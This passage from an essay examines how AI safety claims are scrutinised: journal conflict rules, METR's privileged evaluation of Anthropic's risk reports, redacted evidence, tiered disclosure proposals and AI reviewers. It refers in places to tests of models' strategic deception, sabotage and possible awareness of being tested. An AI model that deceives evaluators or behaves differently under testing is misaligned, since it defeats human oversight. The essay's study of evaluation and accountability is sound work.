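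The complaints process is more vulnerable to conflicts of interest. An advisor who agrees to act as ombudsman can hear complaints against the senior and managing editors, so that someone without a conflict judges them. Any of the seven advisors would be suitable for most complaints. But suppose an author claims that an editor rejected a paper because it embarrassed the labs. Three of the advisors work for labs and three more used to, so only Conitzer has never worked for one. Former lab employees can still be fair, and Christiano and Irving both went on to senior posts at government AI safety institutes. Still, an author with this complaint might reasonably prefer an ombudsman from outside the advisory board.

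### Compared with a conference

Conferences have to find thousands of referees at once. A week after the Alignment Journal opened, the Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026), which publishes the papers from an annual conference, explained why it was giving up that system. When editors assign all the referees at once, it said, they choose them for availability and not necessarily for expertise. It now accepts papers all year, so that an expert editor can pick expert referees for each one.

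The Alignment Journal has the same advantage, and it plans to name its referees, which NeurIPS never does. But its readers would see only the objections that one of the referees chose to pass on, whereas NeurIPS publishes the full reports on accepted papers. NeurIPS also has detailed conflict-of-interest rules that its software can help to enforce.

The journal can afford to pay its referees because it is small. At $600 each, the 76,139 reviews written for ICLR 2026 would have cost about $46 million. Conferences can also run experiments that are too large for the journal. According to the Alignment Journal, the organisers of the AAAI-26 conference attached a clearly labelled AI review to each of 22,977 papers. Of the referees who answered a survey, 46.6% said the AI had caught problems that people would struggle to find, 49.4% said it had missed things that people would catch, and only 13.8%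 said it had changed their own assessment. With four papers on its list, the Alignment Journal will need years to collect comparable evidence about paid referees and reviewer abstracts.

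## Criticism from outside the referee panel

If referees are only a first filter, most of the criticism that Longino's theory requires must come from other people. How much that criticism can achieve depends on who may criticise a claim, how much of the evidence they can see, and whether anyone has to answer them.

A blogger can criticise anything but sees only what is public. In August 2026 Anthropic published a Risk Report on how dangerous it thought its models were. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found a lot of new information, some of it alarming, but was moderately reassured overall, assuming Anthropic was not "silently omitting the worst of it". Readers of the public text could not check that assumption, and Anthropic had no duty to reply.

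### An evaluator inside the company

Anthropic has since announced, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it has begun to give a team from METR, the nonprofit that investigated the break-in at Hugging Face, much the same access as its own employees. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help people who mean harm and some was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would study the private material and publish their conclusions.

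The first question METR examined under high access was whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If it is, each model helps build the next one sooner, and people have less time to find problems in the current one. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company shared internal data for about 11 weeks and let METR interview its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to help from AI.

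*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that scores on a composite of many benchmarks had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. This estimate is uncertain, partly in the way Longino describes, because it depends on an assumption about how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed. Other assumptions gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Because METR published this, anyone who knows about benchmarks can argue for one assumption over another.

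Outsiders cannot argue in the same way about the rest of the evidence. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers speed up. METR had the right to tell readers when Anthropic removed something and whether a finding depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

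Six weeks earlier, Cotra (2026) had explained in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* why this kind of secrecy does lasting damage. Auditors normally check claims against settled standards, but researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra thinks outside evaluators can do valuable work, but that it is too early to talk of "auditing", and that the field cannot develop standards if it has to rely on opaque judgment. Longino's norm of public standards supports this argument. When METR publishes a conclusion without its evidence, other researchers may learn that Anthropic is moving faster, but they learn little about how to tell whether another lab is too.

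### How independent METR is

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although the companies it evaluates have given it access to their models and credit for using them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre where some lab staff also work. Gyges points out that accountants would generally have to withdraw from an audit if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing. Anthropic's own criteria for independence include holding no shares in the company, but that criterion would not exclude someone who lives with an Anthropic employee.

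Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has given METR. This is a serious objection if METR is supposed to restrain the company as a regulator restrains a bank. Longino asks less of critics, who need to be able to see the evidence and say what they think but don't need the power to stop anything. Still, critics have a reason to be gentle with a company that can withdraw their access, much as a junior researcher might be gentle with a future employer.

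The terms have already varied. Anthropic had the right to veto the whole of Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's (2026) *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which assessed another part of the August report. The reviewers state that the company redacted nothing, and that its comments led to minor changes but altered none of their conclusions. They were working under an older agreement and expected different terms in future. Even a rarely used veto can distort the public record, because readers may never hear of a review that the company blocked.

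METR has at least shown that it will disagree with Anthropic in public, and it has done so more than once on the same subject. Their exchange is one of the better-documented cases in which an AI safety claim changed after outside criticism.

### How Anthropic's claim changed

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was an internal survey about how staff used Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed the argument, using some non-public material, and concluded that the evidence in the report was inadequate.

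Some of its objections were ones a careful referee might raise: that the survey was small, that the questions were coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. A more fundamental objection was that Anthropic had considered what would happen if AI took over research completely, but had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research long before that. Correcting the count would not have helped with this, because the fault was in how Anthropic had framed the danger.

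METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Since the model's release, METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field had provided better evidence than the company's report. It is useful to separate a sound conclusion from a poor argument for it because the company might keep using the argument for the next model even if the conclusion is no longer true.

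Anthropic then prepared changes, and METR wrote a second review that took them into account. In May, METR published both reviews, recommended that readers refer to the original review, and said it expected the public version of the report to change accordingly. A similar exchange had taken place over a separate report on sabotage by the same model, when METR (2026) reviewed the version of 11 February and then a revision it received on 3 March.

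By August, Anthropic was addressing the possibility that METR said it had omitted. According to Brinsa, Anthropic wrote in the public version of its new report that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just under two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Both "not yet two" and "about two" were defensible, but "about two" would have given the public a more accurate impression.

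METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe. But it thought they might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress.

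Critics objected, the company revised its argument, critics objected again, and the company changed its position. This sequence is what uptake would look like, but it does not prove that METR caused the change. In the filing, Anthropic instead attributed the change to what it expected from future models, not to anything it had observed in current ones. McCandlish also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, so the company may have been moving in this direction anyway. And while METR could not compel Anthropic to answer, Anthropic was about to sell shares, and investors can sue a company that misleads them in such a filing.

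The exchange also shows how much depended on access. Mowshowitz and thousands of other readers could not have discovered from the public August report that the private one expressed less confidence, and neither could an ordinary referee.

### A conference that asks to see the evidence

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, a paper from May 2026, proposes that conferences obtain some of this access for their referees. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), who work at Oxford, complain that researchers in most of machine learning disclose more when a claim matters more, but that in AI safety they often disclose less. A paper about recognising photographs usually comes with its code and test images, while a company may publish only a paragraph to support its claim that its model gives no dangerous help with biological weapons.

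Under the proposal, authors would list every claim in their paper that a powerful model is safe enough or that a protection is adequate. For each claim, they would request one of three levels of disclosure, and referees could challenge their choice.

| Level | Who can examine the evidence | What the authors may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone, with enough material to rerun the test | As much as the evidence supports |
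| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors; the public gets a summary and the reasons for secrecy | A strong conclusion, with qualifications |
| Restricted | No outside referee | Nothing that would justify releasing the model |

The most useful idea in the proposal is in the last row, where a lab may keep its evidence entirely secret but must then make a weaker claim. Under Longino's norm of uptake, a community that keeps using a doubtful assumption must likewise weaken its claims.

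The paper on deception would fall under these rules whatever it found, because they cover any test of a powerful model's capacity for strategic deception. Unless publication was dangerous, its authors would have to release their 1,000 questions, the graders' instructions and the exact version of the model. They would also have to state how the test differed from ordinary use and what uncertainty remained because the model might have known it was being tested. The rules would therefore require them to disclose the paper's most doubtful background assumption before any referee asked about it.

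Referees can force an assumption into print without testing it. Vishwarupe and colleagues include an invented example in which a panel examines 2,400 secret questions about dangerous weapons. The panel finds the safety claim adequately supported within its stated scope, but notes that the authors had not checked whether the model recognised the test. Readers who see only the label "Confidentially Reviewed" may miss that caveat and not know what to doubt.

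### Who would sit on the secret panel

The panel would have five to seven members serving three-year terms. Academics could join only if they had received no money from a frontier lab in the previous 24 months. Members would have to withdraw from any paper by someone they had published with in the previous five years, or by an organisation that had funded them in the previous 24 months. Lab researchers could advise when nobody else had the expertise, but they could not vote.

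These rules are much stricter than NeurIPS's conflict rules for referees, and in a small field they would often leave seats on the panel empty. If each member of a five-person panel had a 30% chance of having published with one of a paper's authors in the past five years, all five could judge the paper only about 17% of the time, and fewer than three could about 16% of the time. The 30% figure is invented and may be too high for a large field, but it is plausible for people who study scheming. A list of substitutes would solve the problem if there were enough qualified people to put on it.

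The rules are looser for professional evaluators. Vishwarupe and colleagues would admit staff of an organisation such as METR as long as no single frontier developer supplied most of its funds. An organisation that got 30% of its income from each of three labs would qualify, even though 90% of its income came from the industry. A limit on total funding from all labs would be easy to add.

Secret material would go to a trusted host, such as a government AI safety institute, an independent evaluator or a university laboratory with secure facilities. The conference would choose the host by subject, so that authors could not pick the most lenient one.

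This arrangement conflicts with double-anonymised review, because the host has to know who sent the material. Vishwarupe and colleagues would give the host the authors' names but remove them from the panel's package. The panel could not then apply the five-year rule itself, so the host or the conference would have to compare the names. The package may also include logs from a model that nobody else has, and an experienced panellist would recognise the lab from these, just as referees do in ordinary review when a paper uses an unreleased model. It would be more honest to tell the panel which lab is involved and keep anonymity for papers where it works.

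The panel would start with at most five papers per conference, each taking 40 to 60 hours of members' time. Silva's 28 papers on the field's most serious worries were spread over six years, and not all of them would have needed secrecy, so this limit is more adequate than it seems beside the thousands of papers NeurIPS receives.

The harder problem is that labs do not have to submit anything. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that labs want the legitimacy that refereeing confers. This is true of much lab research, but less true of the documents that accompany new models. Their main example is Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, when the company published a technical report and a risk assessment with key sections redacted. They call this the most cooperative disclosure currently observable. No NeurIPS rule would have applied, because Anthropic did not need a conference's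 permission to release a model.

### Telling referees about the conflicts

RAND, an American research institute, tells referees about the authors' conflicts of interest and asks whether these affected the work, which is less drastic than excluding conflicted people. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) published a full account of this process in July with their paper, *AI Security Priorities*.

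Three of the authors work for Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems for labs and governments, and two of them founded it and own shares. Irregular's staff helped design the interviews and the workshop in which experts ranked priorities for the field. The experts ranked specifications for high-quality security testing as the second most cost-effective priority. Irregular sells such testing, and the authors acknowledge in their disclosure that the recommendation could enlarge its market. The experts may well have been right about the ranking.

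RAND gave its referees this information before they read the paper. It asked them whether the design of the interviews, workshop or scoring could have favoured the conflicted authors, and whether the recommendations were proportionate to the evidence. The referees also had to declare their own relationships, and RAND states that none had a financial interest in organisations the recommendations could affect.

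Asking about the design is a good way to look for unintended influence. A referee who received only the finished ranking would probably check whether the authors had added up the scores correctly, but one who knows that a company with something to sell helped design the workshop may ask who was invited and which options were on the list. The deception paper would benefit from a similar question, such as whether someone with no stake in the training method would have chosen the same test.

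RAND justifies the practice by citing research in which referees scrutinised papers more closely when they knew of authors' conflicts. But in a large randomised trial at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, which Leslie John and colleagues published in 2019, referees who received authors' conflict disclosures rated papers much the same as referees who did not. RAND's specific questions may work better than a bare disclosure, since referees then know what to do with the information. However, RAND's statement gives only the questions, so readers cannot tell what the referees answered or whether the authors changed anything in response.

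### Reducing the power of one review

Outside critics can also examine the referees' reports instead of the paper. In October 2026, Wang and colleagues proposed separating criticism from decision, and they tried the proposal on one borderline conference submission. Under their proposal, a second judge checks whether each influential objection is supported by the evidence, rests on a correct reading of the paper, and is serious enough to affect the decision.

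They tested two arrangements. In one, ChatGPT-5.1 critiqued the paper without scoring it, and four people recorded where they agreed or disagreed with the critique and what it had left out. In the other, the AI read human referees' critiques and worked out what score each one seemed to justify. It found that some referees' scores did not match their reasons. An area chair saw the results of both and found the decision neither clearly easier nor clearly harder.

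All four people found it easier to supervise the AI's critique than to write a review in the usual way, but they did not have to consult the original manuscript, and only two did. Someone who starts from a finished critique will tend to think about the points in it. If the critique left out the question of whether the deception test measured deception, a supervisor who had not read the paper would be unlikely to notice. One submission can show that people can carry out the procedure, as Wang and colleagues say, but not that it produces better decisions.

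The Unjournal, a nonprofit that works mainly on economics and other social sciences, does not accept or reject papers, so one hostile evaluation cannot keep a paper from readers. It pays experts to evaluate research that is already online, then publishes their reports and ratings, along with any reply from the authors. Evaluators may sign or remain anonymous.

This would suit the dispute over the deception test rather well. One evaluator could explain why the test measures deception and another why it measures role-playing, and nobody would have to combine their judgments. The weakness is that authors can ignore both. A journal can make them qualify a claim before it accepts the paper, while the Unjournal can only make the objection easy to find. Many more people could take part in such criticism if conferences gave it a place. Vishwarupe and colleagues mention a 2025 proposal by Rylan Schaeffer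 and others for a conference track for refutations and critiques, which would give researchers some credit for showing that a published result was wrong.

### Whether an AI reviewer adds a point of view

AI reviewers could examine every paper, however obscure, and they have no careers that an angry author could damage. The survey at AAAI-26 also suggests that they notice different things than human reviewers do.

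But few of the referees there said the AI review had changed their assessment. Perhaps most of the problems it found were minor, or perhaps referees who had already made up their minds did not want to start again. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right, and the difference matters because the second would be a failure of uptake.

Wang and colleagues doubt that AI reviewers can escape the faults of human ones. Developers train and test these systems on past reviews, which record what referees thought, not whether they were right. If referees have trusted a deception test for years, a model trained on their reports will probably rate it as reliable too. This argument is strongest for judgments of novelty and importance, and much weaker for checks the model can run itself. An AI reviewer with the deception paper's data could find the statistical error in its comparison with the older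 method, whatever past referees had thought.

Adding more AI reviewers of the same kind would help little. If the errors of any two copies of a model had a correlation of 0.9, ten copies would be equivalent to about 1.1 independent reviewers, by the formula for correlated errors. Adding one human referee whose mistakes were unrelated to the model's would help far more than adding nine extra copies.

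The companies that build the best models also make the claims that most need checking. A model trained partly on a lab's own papers, by people who think the lab's tests are sensible, could easily come to treat those tests as normal, so the lab could influence reviews without tampering with the model. A human referee who does the same affects only the few papers she reads, but one popular model could affect every panel at a conference, including panels whose members have no lab ties.

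Editors can test for the cruder forms of this bias by giving the model the same paper several times, changing only the name of the company whose method the paper evaluates, and comparing the reviews. They could also use models from competing labs, or a model with published weights, which its developer could not alter between rounds of review. None of these measures would expose an assumption that all the labs share. For that, an editor could instruct the model to argue that the deception test does not measure deception, then ask a person who has read the paper whether the argument is any good.
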